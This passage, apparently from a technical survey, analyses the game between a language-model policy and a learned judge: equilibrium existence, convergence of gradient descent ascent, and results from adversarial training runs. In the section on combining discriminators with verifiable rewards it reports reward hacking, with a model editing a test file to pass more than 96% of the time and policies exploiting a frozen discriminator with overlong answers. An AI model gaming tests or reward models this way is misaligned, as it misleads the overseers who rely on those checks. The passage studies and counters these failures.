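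Compactness can fail in ordinary reward modeling. If answer A beat answer B in every comparison, widening A's score lead over B always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, so the judge has no best response. Bounding the scores or penalizing large gaps solves this. With a penalty of 0.01 times the squared gap, the best gap is about 2.8 points.

In a zero-sum game, all of the follower's best responses give the leader the same payoff, so it doesn't matter which one the follower picks. In other games, the leader's payoff can depend on how the follower breaks ties. *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes two standard rules. An optimistic leader assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, and a pessimistic leader assumes that the follower picks the best response that is worst for the leader.

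The tie-breaking rule determines whether the earlier game between flashy and plain answers has an equilibrium. If the policy commits to exactly half plain answers, the judge does equally well by being strict or trusting. The policy gets 3.5 if the judge is trusting and 1.5 if it is strict, so an optimistic leader commits to exactly half. A pessimistic leader wants slightly more than half, but it can always do better by moving closer to half, so it has no best commitment. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) proves the same contrast for risk-averse players. With compact choice sets and continuous payoffs, an optimistic equilibrium always exists, but a pessimistic one may not.

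On a computer, the missing optimum is less of a problem than the sudden drop in payoff next to it. If the policy can set its share of plain answers only in steps of one percentage point, even a pessimistic leader has a best choice, 51%, which earns 3.49. But if a training error lowers the share by two points, to 49%, the judge becomes strict and the payoff drops to 1.51.

### Judges with many best responses

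Gauthier and colleagues rule out ties by assuming that the judge's loss is strongly convex, which gives it a single minimum. That assumption fails for an overparameterized judge, one with more parameters than training examples, because many settings of its weights can fit the data equally well.

Suppose a judge scores an answer as w₁ times its level of detail plus w₂ times its number of sources. Every answer in the training data has one unit of each and a true value of 2, so any weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. But an answer with two units of detail and no sources scores 2 under weights (1, 1), 4 under (2, 0) and 0 under (0, 2). Gradient descent reaches (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0), but (2, 0) if it starts from (1.5, −0.5). The judge's response therefore depends on its training history as well as on the policy. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*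 (2022) studies this effect, in which the optimization method determines which of several equally good solutions is reached.

The ambiguity can affect a leader because real judges train on a sample and then score answers outside it, where tied judges can disagree. If the judge fitted every answer the policy might write, all the tied judges would give the leader the same average score. The Hessian in the example also has no inverse, so the steering term is undefined. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) warns more generally that small changes in the follower's problem can cause large changes in the leader's gradient.

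A small penalty on the squared weights restores a unique response, close to (1, 1) in the example. But the penalty also determines how the judge scores unfamiliar answers, even though it isn't based on evidence about what people prefer. Another approach, described in the 2026 paper, treats the follower's choice as a function instead of a set of weights, so different weights that produce the same scores count as one response.

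### The formulations compared

The conditions below mostly hold when a policy can be any distribution over finitely many answers, but a particular network may be unable to represent the equilibrium distribution. The survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025) says that games between a reward model and a language model have theoretically guaranteed training methods, which is too strong a claim for the models that developers actually train.

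| Formulation | Equilibrium targeted | Existence | Uniqueness | For language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator against gold answers | Nash | Convex, compact sets of distributions and scores | A KL penalty makes the policy unique, but not always the judge | Conditions hold for distributions and scores, not for weights |
| Policy against the worst plausible judge | Stackelberg, policy first | Compact set of reward models, continuous payoff | A KL penalty makes the policy unique | Conditions hold for distributions, but swapping max and min is an idealization |
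| Policy leads, judge retrains | Stackelberg, policy first | Compact sets, continuous objectives, ties broken in the policy's favor | Strong convexity makes the judge's response unique, but not always the policy's commitment | Bounded weights allow existence; strong convexity fails unless only a final layer retrains, with a weight penalty |
| Judge leads, policy optimizes | Stackelberg, judge first | Compact set of judges, continuous designer's objective | A KL penalty makes the policy's response unique, but not always the judge | The response is unique as a distribution, not as a set of weights |
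| Two policies move at once under a frozen judge | Nash | Finitely many answers | A KL penalty on both policies | Conditions hold for distributions, not for weights |
| One policy answers and another revises under a frozen judge | Stackelberg, answering policy first | Finitely many answers | KL penalties on both policies and reference policies that can give every answer | Conditions hold for distributions, not for weights |

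Pessimism gives a unique policy even when the set of reward models is not convex. For each reward model, the KL-penalized payoff is strictly concave in the policy's distribution. The minimum of these payoffs over a compact set of reward models is also strictly concave, so only one distribution can be optimal.

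## Whether alternating gradient updates converge

Even when a game has a single equilibrium, training may never reach it, because each player follows the gradient of its own objective, and that gradient changes whenever the other player updates. In the simplest training method, gradient descent ascent, the minimizing player steps down its gradient and the maximizing player steps up, either at the same time or in turn.

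### Circling the equilibrium

The game f(x, y) = xy, where x is chosen to minimize f and y to maximize it, is a small version of the APO game without its constraints. Here y is how much flashier the policy's answers are than the gold answers, and x is the number of points the judge gives per unit of flashiness. The policy's average score then exceeds the gold average by xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the judge gives no points for flashiness and the policy's answers are exactly as flashy as the gold answers.

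The slope for x is y, and the slope for y is x. Simultaneous steps of size 0.1 give

x′ = x − 0.1y, y′ = y + 0.1x.

Squaring both equations and adding them cancels the cross terms and gives x′² + y′² = 1.01 · (x² + y²). Each step therefore moves the players farther from the equilibrium, and after 100 steps their distance from it has grown by 64%.

With alternating steps, y responds to the new x:

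x′ = x − 0.1y, y′ = y + 0.1x′ = 0.1x + 0.99y.

The determinant of this update, the factor by which it scales areas, is 1 · 0.99 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 1, so the players spiral neither out nor in. The quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy stays exactly constant, and they travel around a slightly flattened circle forever, about once every 63 rounds. In each cycle, the judge rewards flashiness and the policy becomes flashier. The judge then penalizes flashiness, the policy becomes plainer than the gold source, and the judge goes back to rewarding it.

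*Generative Adversarial Nets* has the same min-max structure. Smaller steps do not make the updates converge. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) shows that simultaneous steps fail on every bilinear game (one that is linear in each player's choice) if the step sizes are constant, never negative, or equal for both players. With step sizes α and β, the update matrix for the game xy has determinant 1 + αβ, which is below 1 only when one player's step size is negative, so that player steps in the wrong direction. The paper proposes a schedule that includes such steps.

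### What a penalty changes

Now give each player a quadratic penalty of strength 0.5, so that x pays 0.25x² and y pays 0.25y². Simultaneous steps become

x′ = 0.95x − 0.1y, y′ = 0.95y + 0.1x,

and each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.95² + 0.1² = 0.9125. After 50 steps, the squared distance is about 1% of its starting value. Alternating steps have a determinant of 0.95² = 0.9025, so they converge slightly faster. They also need less of a penalty. At this step size, any small positive strength is enough for alternating steps, while simultaneous steps need a strength above about 0.05.

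The KL penalty has this effect for the policy because it gives the policy a single best response to settle on. For the judge, a penalty on its weights plays the same role, as does the loss on human comparisons in APO. One penalty can be enough, since simultaneous steps with a penalty of strength 0.5 on the policy alone have a determinant of 0.96 and still converge. Convergence is less certain for neural networks, because an objective that is strongly concave in the policy's probabilities may not be strongly concave in its weights.

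A penalty also moves the equilibrium unless it is centered there. Suppose the reference policy is one unit flashier than the gold source, so that the policy's penalty is 0.25(y − 1)² instead. The steps then converge to y = 0.2 and x = −0.4, so the policy remains a little too flashy and the judge keeps deducting points for flashiness.

Anchored gradient descent ascent pulls both players toward a fixed point, often their starting point. The players reach the equilibrium of the original game only if this pull fades relative to the gradients, whereas a KL penalty usually keeps its strength. *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (Ruiz, Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies smooth convex-concave games, in which the payoff is convex in the minimizing player's choice and concave in the other player's. It improves on an earlier bound on the squared gradient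 after t steps, which shrinks more slowly than 1/t.

### Averaging past play

Players that circle an equilibrium spend time on every side of it, so their average position can converge even though the players do not. In the unpenalized game, each alternating step changes x by −0.1y, so the average of y over T rounds is (x₀ − x_T)/(0.1T). If the players start at x = 1 and y = 0, x stays between about −1 and 1, so after 1,000 rounds the average of y is within about 0.02 of zero.

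Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026), in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, prove a general convergence bound for zero-sum games with finitely many options. They measure distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain if each switched to its best response to the other's current strategy. After T alternating steps of a small enough constant size η, the gap of the averaged strategies is at most 15/(2ηT), from any starting point. Their proof is machine-checked in the language Lean. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) had proved this 1/T rate only when the game has an equilibrium that uses every option or the starting point is close to an equilibrium.

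In the earlier game with two answers and one deduction, the theorem holds for step sizes up to 0.18. At 0.18, it guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after about 4,200 rounds. The guarantee for simultaneous steps is weaker, with a bound on the gap proportional to 1/√T after T rounds.

Nan and colleagues also show that the averaging is essential, by giving a game with two options per player in which the gap of the latest strategies stays away from zero at every step size. To use the averaged strategy of a language model, a developer would have to store and mix the past policies. Averaging the judge is simpler when the payoff is linear in its scores, because the developer can average past judges' scores.

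### Extragradient and optimistic steps

The extragradient method makes the latest strategies converge without moving the equilibrium. Each player takes a trial step, measures its slope at the trial point, then returns and takes the real step with that slope. For xy, this gives

x′ = x − 0.1(y + 0.1x) = 0.99x − 0.1y, y′ = y + 0.1(x − 0.1y) = 0.99y + 0.1x.

Each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.9901, so it takes about 460 steps to fall to 1% of its initial value, compared with 50 for the penalty. Optimistic steps avoid the second gradient computation by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which extrapolates the other player's movement. They converge at almost the same rate here. According to Nan and colleagues, earlier work proved that the latest strategies converge under both methods for a broad class of constrained games that includes smooth convex-concave ones.

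Those guarantees assume exact gradients. Suppose every gradient has an independent random error with a total variance of 1. At a step size of 0.1, extragradient removes about 1% of the squared distance per step, while the errors add about 0.01, so the squared distance settles at around 1 on average. Smaller steps do not help, because at a step size of 0.01 the percentage removed and the amount added are both a hundred times smaller. With plain steps and the penalty of strength 0.5, the squared distance settles at about 0.11 when the step size is 0.1, and at about 0.01 when it is 0.01.

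*Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2026) uses a similar remedy. It applies extragradient and optimistic steps to a slightly perturbed game, then bounds the error this causes. If the developer fixes the number of steps T in advance, the gap shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The result covers convex-concave games with random errors that average zero and have bounded variance.

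### A fast follower and a slow leader

The players can also converge if their step sizes differ. The earlier example −x² + 5xy − y², in which the policy picks x to lower the payoff and the judge picks y to raise it, has a local minimax point at (0, 0). If both players take simultaneous steps of 0.01, the determinant of the update matrix is 1.002 and they spiral out. If the judge's step is raised to 0.02, the determinant is 0.984 and they converge. If the two step sizes are then swapped, the determinant is 1.024 and they spiral out faster than with equal steps.

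*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) proves a general version for zero-sum games without convexity. A stationary point attracts nearby players at every speed ratio above some finite threshold exactly when it is a strict local minimax point. In the example, that threshold is 1. The theorem does not guarantee that training gets close to such a point.

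Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, had already proved convergence with noisy gradients for adversarial networks. Their proof requires both step sizes to shrink over time, with the generator's becoming negligible relative to the discriminator's. They also assume bounded parameters, random errors that average zero, and gradients that change smoothly, which excludes networks with the common ReLU units. Their strongest assumption is that the discriminator has a locally attracting solution for each generator, and that a generator facing those solutions also has an attracting point. This is much of what a developer would want to establish, though they note that weight decay can help make the assumption hold.

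In a zero-sum game, the argument by Heusel and colleagues supports convergence to a local Stackelberg equilibrium with the slower player as leader. They call the limit a local Nash equilibrium, which is too strong, because the example above meets their assumptions but converges to (0, 0), which is not a Nash equilibrium.

Another advantage of zero-sum games is that the leader's ordinary gradient is correct once an unconstrained follower has reached its optimum. At that point, the payoff's slope with respect to the follower's parameters is zero, and so is the steering term, which has that slope as a factor. In iterative RLHF, the judge minimizes prediction error instead, so the slope need not be zero even at the judge's optimum, and a fast judge does not remove the need for the steering term.

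Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, include the term in the leader's update. In the example, the leader's gradient becomes

−2x + 5y + 2.5 · (5x − 2y) = 10.5x.

This no longer depends on y, so the leader moves straight toward zero whatever the follower does. They prove that in zero-sum games the only stable points of such dynamics are local Stackelberg equilibria. For games that are not zero-sum, including iterative RLHF, they prove only that the dynamics converge to a stable point if they start near it.

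Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, avoid having to start near a solution by assuming that the follower's objective is strongly concave. The leader's problem can have any smooth shape. Let κ be the largest curvature of the payoff divided by the smallest curvature of the follower's objective. The follower's step has to be larger than the leader's by a factor proportional to κ², which is 10,000 when κ is 100, ignoring constants.

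The target is a point where the leader's loss, measured after the follower's best response, has a slope of at most ε. With exact gradients, the number of steps grows like κ²/ε². With noisy gradients, the number of samples grows like κ³/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as many samples. If the follower's objective is concave but not strongly concave, halving ε takes 256 times as many. As noted earlier, a judge's objective is generally strongly concave only if training updates just the judge's final layer and includes a weight penalty.

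Like the rates for PARL and the penalty method, this guarantee concerns stationary points, which may not be the leader's best choice. It also applies to an iterate drawn at random from the run, not to the last one, and the follower may keep changing after the leader has nearly stopped. In a convex-concave game, Lin and colleagues suggest training twice, once with y as the fast player to find x and once with x as the fast player to find y. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) relaxes the concavity assumption and proves that noisy alternating steps converge under a Polyak-Łojasiewicz-type condition, like the one in PARL's proof.

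A follower can update quickly only if the leader updates slowly. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* warns that full best responses by both players can destabilize training, because a large change in either player invalidates what the other has just learned. The game xy with penalties of strength 0.5 shows this. The best responses are x = −2y and y = 2x, so each full round multiplies x by −4. If x moves only a tenth of the way to its best response while y responds fully, each round halves x instead.

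### Cycles that the remedies cannot escape

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) show in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* that alternating gradient updates and related methods can fail to converge when the game is not convex-concave. They study smooth, unconstrained games whose gradients do not keep pushing the players outward. They assume that random errors average zero and have bounded variance, and that step sizes shrink toward zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Under these conditions, simultaneous, alternating, extragradient and optimistic updates all eventually follow the path that infinitely small steps would trace. If nearby paths lead into a cycle, players that start close enough to the cycle and take small enough steps enter it with high probability under any of these methods.

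One of their examples adds 0.01 · (y²/2 − y⁴/4) to xy. The added term pushes y away from zero when y is small and back toward zero when y is large. These effects balance near a circle of radius 1.15, and the players stay there. Extragradient's inward pull is proportional to the square of the step size, but the added term's push is proportional to the step size itself, so the push is stronger when the steps are small enough.

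That game has no Nash equilibrium, since its only stationary point is (0, 0), where y locally minimizes the payoff it is meant to maximize. But another of their examples has a stable solution near x = 0.08 and y = 0.4, and an unstable cycle around it repels players that approach from outside. Averaging does not solve the problem either, because the average can settle at a point that is not stationary.

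*On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) proves that no algorithm meeting two basic conditions can avoid such failures in every game. The algorithm must stop where both players' slopes are zero, and it must avoid strict maxima, where each player could lower its own loss by moving in any direction. Letcher constructs a game whose losses are smooth and grow without limit in every direction, but whose only stationary point is a strict maximum. Any algorithm that meets both conditions must cycle or diverge in this game. Unlike the analysis by Hsieh and colleagues, this result covers exact gradients and constant step sizes.

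Letcher also gives a zero-sum game in which many existing methods almost never converge when their steps are small:

f(x, y) = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4.

These gradient methods include alternating, extragradient and optimistic steps, as well as several that anticipate the other player's learning. A leader that minimizes f over x has a best commitment at x = 0, where the follower can get at most 1/4. Any other x gives the follower more. At x = 0, the follower reaches 1/4 at both y = 1 and y = −1, but the slope for x is nonzero at both points. The equilibrium is therefore not a stationary point, and these methods can't settle on it because gradient steps move the leader away.

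Therefore, no single quantity can serve as a general measure of progress the way the loss does when one model trains alone. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends tracking the leader's loss in a Stackelberg game, but that loss is informative only if the follower is close to its best response. Hsieh and colleagues and Letcher use two-parameter examples to prove that there are games in which the updates fail to converge. They leave open whether large networks cycle in the same way.

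### How hard an equilibrium is to compute

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, study how much computation any algorithm needs to find an approximate local equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than a small amount through a small change. Their payoffs are smooth but need not be convex or concave in either player's parameters, and their constraints link the players, so the values x can take depend on y. Such an equilibrium always exists in this setting, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method. It also includes computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game.

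Daskalakis and colleagues also prove a bound that does not depend on any unproved conjecture. If an algorithm can only query the payoff and its gradient, the number of queries it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters. By contrast, in ordinary minimization, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum with a number of queries proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

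A policy and a judge usually have separate constraints, so these theorems did not cover them. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) extended PPAD-hardness to bilinear payoffs, but still required linked constraints. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even with separate constraints, when every parameter ranges freely between 0 and 1. Unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm, no method can solve it in time that grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

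This is a worst-case statement, and a particular judge and policy may be much easier to train. The rates of Lin and colleagues show that games with separate constraints remain tractable when they are concave in the follower's choice.

### What language models add

An image generator can receive the discriminator's gradient through every pixel. A language model produces discrete words, so its training algorithm estimates the gradient from the scores of sampled answers. Suppose the policy writes flashy and plain answers equally often, flashy answers score 0.2 points higher on average, and other features make scores vary with a standard deviation of 1. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of a flashy answer is 0.05. An estimate from one answer, after subtracting the average score, has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging over 100 answers reduces the random error to the size of the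 gradient, but if the score difference is only 0.02, this takes 10,000 answers. Relative to the gradient's size, the estimates are therefore least reliable close to an equilibrium, where the gradient vanishes. For the same reason, the best rate in Lin and colleagues' analysis requires batch sizes that grow like 1/ε².

Developers also alternate between the players for far fewer rounds than the theory assumes. The APO and iterated RLHF experiments described earlier ran for at most three or four rounds. In the game xy with steps of 0.1, that many rounds cover about a twentieth of the circle, which is so little that circling can look like steady progress.

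Each turn in RLHF, however, contains many updates, so it is closer to a full best response than to a small step. The earlier example in which the policy chooses a level of detail shows that full best responses can diverge. The equilibrium level is 3.96, but if the policy starts at 4 and both players respond fully in each round, the level goes to 3.8, 5.2, 0.4 and then 55. If the policy moves only a tenth of the way to its best response in each round, the level converges to 3.96. Stopping each policy run early or limiting its distance from the previous policy can therefore stabilize training. Stable training does not imply good answers, though, since the answers at this equilibrium are poor.

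The theorems for noisy gradients also assume that the errors average out, or that any bias fades during training. A judge that trains on answers from older policies follows the gradient for a mixture of policies rather than for the current one, and drawing more samples from the same mixture does not remove that bias.

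## What joint training runs have shown

The theorems don't show whether a large policy and judge settle, cycle or drift when they train together. APO trained for only three epochs, and the variant that kept updating the same judge failed in the third epoch. Since late 2025, several groups have instead run the game for hundreds or thousands of small updates. In every run below, the judge learns to distinguish the policy's answers from gold answers.

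### One model as policy and critic

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai and colleagues train a single language model as both policy and critic. Their method, RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization), uses the maximum-likelihood game derived earlier. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic then receives the question, an expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and either picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.

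A simpler critic reads one answer at a time and labels it "expert" or "policy". The policy gets a reward of 1 if its answer is labeled "expert" and 0 otherwise. Once the policy imitates the expert perfectly, its answers have the same distribution as the expert's, so every labeling rule is right half the time. If the critic guesses, the rewards are random, and training on them pushes the policy in random directions, away from the solution it has reached.

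Letting the critic declare a tie removes noise from the policy's reward. On the two math tasks, the critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0 for picking the policy's and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie is its best choice whenever its best guess has less than a 55% chance of being right. The policy gets 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0 if the critic picks the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. If the policy imitates the expert perfectly, the critic does best by always declaring a tie, and the policy then gets a constant 0.6. The game is not zero-sum, since the two rewards add up to 1.15 after a tie and 1 otherwise.

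*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a judge that did not train alongside the policy. The judge had to choose between answers that were sometimes nearly identical, which made the rewards so unreliable that training barely converged.

RARO also keeps a replay buffer, a store of all the policy's past answers. Half of the critic's comparisons come from the buffer and half from the current batch. Each gradient step trains both roles on a mixed batch.

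Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 54.4% accuracy, compared with 40.7% after supervised training on the same expert answers and 57.7% after reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers. On DeepMath, a collection of general math problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5%, compared with 49.3% for the best alternative without a checking program and 66.2% for training with one.

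They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic reads one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |
| Supervised training, for comparison | 35.7% |

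The choice of test problems alone gives each figure a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the loss from removing ties could be chance. The loss from removing replay is harder to attribute to chance, and the training curves also suggest that replay matters. Without it, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic declared a tie every time. Cai and colleagues think the policy was cycling through tricks that the critic no longer detected.

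The critic that did not reason also ended up declaring only ties. Such a critic gives every answer the same reward, like the constant judge in APO's unconstrained game, so the policy learns nothing. Always declaring ties is not an equilibrium if the critic could identify the expert's answer more than 55% of the time. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce verdicts that the critic sometimes gives, so a critic that declares only ties will keep doing so.

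In the full method, the share of ties settled at about 70% after 150 steps. The policy solved only 41.3% of the test problems, so this stability is not a sign of perfect imitation. If its accuracy on training problems was similar, the critic was returning a tie for many wrong answers.

The appendix reports less stable behavior on poetry. With the 7-billion-parameter model, both roles' rewards oscillated, as did the score on validation prompts, though that score rose overall. Cai and colleagues add that the critic may prefer vastly different answers at different steps. On Countdown, a 3-billion-parameter model improved and then got worse, but so did the same model trained with the checking program, so the game between the two roles was probably not the cause. The published scores for every method come from the checkpoint with the best validation performance, so a late decline would not lower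 them.

### Generative adversarial distillation

Distillation trains a smaller student model on the outputs of a larger teacher. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, with access to its text but not its probabilities. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), treats the student as the policy and the teacher's answers as the gold answers. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added scoring layer, and it minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss with the teacher's answer as the winner of each pair. The game is the same as APO's, except that GAD uses no human comparisons and updates both players on every batch instead of in alternating epochs.

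The student trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It writes eight answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, and raises the probability of answers that scored above the average.

Before the game starts, both models warm up for one epoch. The student trains on the teacher's answers, and the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. With a 7-billion-parameter student, the full method scored 50.8 on held-out chat prompts, according to GPT-4o. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered this to 49.7, and skipping the discriminator's lowered it to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from supervised training alone. Ye and colleagues explain that the discriminator gives weak feedback when it can tell the answers apart too easily. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy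 Distillation* (2026) suggests the same reason for GAD's small gains on mathematics, where the student starts far from the teacher.

The clearest evidence for retraining the discriminator comes from a comparison with a frozen one. Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator for two epochs on the answers of a warmed-up student, froze it, and then trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept training, they saw no such collapse in the remaining two epochs, or about 1,600 steps.

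The student did not converge to a copy of the teacher. The 14-billion-parameter student averaged 439 tokens per answer on the chat prompts, a third more than the teacher's 329. It averaged 322 tokens before distillation and 319 after supervised training, so it could match the teacher's length, but the game made its answers longer. Its GPT-4o score of 52.1 was above the teacher's 51.7, though the extra length may have helped. Ye and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length, so the published scores would not reveal whether a run later drifted toward very long answers.

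*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a mismatch between the two players' objectives. The discriminator only has to score the teacher above the student, while GRPO depends on differences among the student's own answers. Suppose two student answers trail the teacher's by an average of two points. If both trail by two, the discriminator's average loss is 0.13; if one trails by one point and the other by three, it is 0.18. In general, for a given average gap, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. When the scores are nearly equal, GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation, which magnifies whatever noise remains. RARO leaves out this division.

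In a GAD run of 1,500 steps, Cui and colleagues found that about 8.5% of groups were flat, meaning that the spread of scores within the group was less than 15% of the overall spread. This share barely changed during training. They added a loss that pulls each group's scores toward the spacing of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. This reduced the share of flat groups to below 2%, and each remaining flat group consisted of eight identical answers. However, if the student matched the teacher exactly, the discriminator would ideally score all answers equally, but the added loss makes it rank them anyway, which pushes the student away from the game's solution.

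### Persistent negatives and replay

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trace part of GAD's instability to the answers that the discriminator learns to score low, which they call negatives. If the discriminator can represent any score, its optimum is

r(x, y) = log(τ(y|x) / q(y|x)),

plus any amount that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Here τ is the teacher's distribution and q is the distribution of negatives. In GAD, q is the current student, so the correct score changes with every update to the student.

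Suppose the teacher writes answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student does the reverse. The optimal discriminator scores A 2.77 points above B. If the student then overshoots and writes A 95% of the time, the optimal discriminator scores A 1.56 points below B, a swing of 4.33 points. If half of the negatives instead come from a period when the student wrote each answer equally often, A's lead falls only from 2.01 points to 0.42. The score is steadier but slower to adjust, since the discriminator still rewards A after the student has begun to overuse it.

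Training only on fresh answers also discards information. If the student stops inventing facts and starts refusing questions, invented facts disappear from the discriminator's training data. Nothing then keeps their score low, and the student can return to them.

Ma and colleagues keep a pool of the latest 4,096 comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch from it, while the student still trains only on its own fresh answers. They distilled GPT-5-Chat into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with three runs per method for each. Three judge models then scored the answers on four sets of prompts. Training with the pool beat ordinary GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points for each pair of student and judge. In one case, with the Qwen student and a Qwen3.5 judge, the pool raised the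 score more than the adversarial game itself did. Supervised training averaged 42.5, ordinary GAD 42.6, and GAD with the pool 43.9.

In one run of 748 updates, they also checked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the current student's.

| Discriminator accuracy | Fresh answers only | With the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Standard deviation over the run | 8.7 points | 6.8 points |
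| Lowest value | 41.4% | 46.1% |
| Times below 50% | 6 | 1 |

During the dips below 50%, the student had found answers that the discriminator rated above the teacher's. The dips became rarer but did not disappear. The averages near 90% mean that the discriminator could still easily tell the students from the teacher. This does not rule out an equilibrium, because a small student may be unable to copy GPT-5-Chat any more closely.

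The convergence results for averaging past play do not carry over to replay, though the two are similar. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if each player in a finite zero-sum game keeps choosing a best response to the average of the other's past choices, the averages converge to an equilibrium. RARO's critic trains partly on past play, since half of its comparisons come from a buffer covering the policy's whole history. But the policy trains only against the latest critic, and the developer keeps the latest policy, not the average. Ma and colleagues' pool holds only about the last 16 steps, so it smooths recent changes but cannot retain tricks from much earlier in the run.

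In the circling game xy, mixing in recent play makes matters worse. Suppose half of the judge's gradient comes from the policy's current position and half from its previous one, y − 0.1x. The judge's step is then

x′ = x − 0.1 · (y − 0.05x) = 1.005x − 0.1y.

Replay raises the determinant of the alternating update from 1 to 1.005, so the players spiral outward. It lags behind the other player, whereas optimistic steps, which converge, extrapolate ahead. The benefit of replay in real runs must therefore come from something this game lacks. The judge here has only one parameter and so has nothing to forget, while a large network has to keep the scores of many different tricks low at once.

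### A discriminator combined with verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can check an answer's correctness but not its style, and sometimes the policy can pass the check by cheating. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiply the program's reward by a discriminator's, a method they call VARL. An answer that fails the check earns 0, and one that passes earns the discriminator's estimated probability that it is a demonstration rather than the policy's work.

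The multiplication keeps correctness primary and bounds the reward between 0 and 1. It also lets the discriminator train only on answers that pass, so it cannot rely on errors to recognize the policy's answers. To limit forgetting, half of the discriminator's negatives come from recent answers and half from a random sample of all passing answers so far. The discriminator is updated only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%.

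On a bug-fixing task, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human ones. Training on the unit tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs. Training with a discriminator but no tests kept edits small but did not improve accuracy.

One experiment used Countdown-Code, a version of the Countdown number puzzle in which the model can pass by editing the test file. With the flawed test as the only reward, the model cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. Under VARL, cheating rose around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

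The formula for the best discriminator explains why cheating fell. About 10% of the demonstrations cheated. Suppose 60% of the policy's passing answers cheat, and the discriminator's output depends only on whether an answer cheats. A cheating answer then has a 0.10/(0.10 + 0.60), or 14%, chance of being a demonstration, while an honest one has a 69% chance and so earns a much higher reward.

The same formula implies that the run did not end at an equilibrium. If about 2% of the passing answers cheat at the end, the best discriminator for that policy scores cheating answers at 83% and honest ones at 48%, so cheating would again earn a higher reward. Replaying a random sample of past answers may have kept cheating from returning, because the sample still contained the cheating from around step 30. The run was also short, at about 117 steps (one epoch of 15,000 training problems, with 128 per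 step). Replay may have produced a better policy than the equilibrium would have, since a policy at equilibrium would copy the demonstrations exactly and cheat 10% of the time.

Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their engineering reduced instability but did not eliminate it. In story writing, a discriminator that read full stories relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories oscillated widely. These swings look much like the circling game, with length in place of flashiness. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone made training more stable.

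### Longer runs and larger judges

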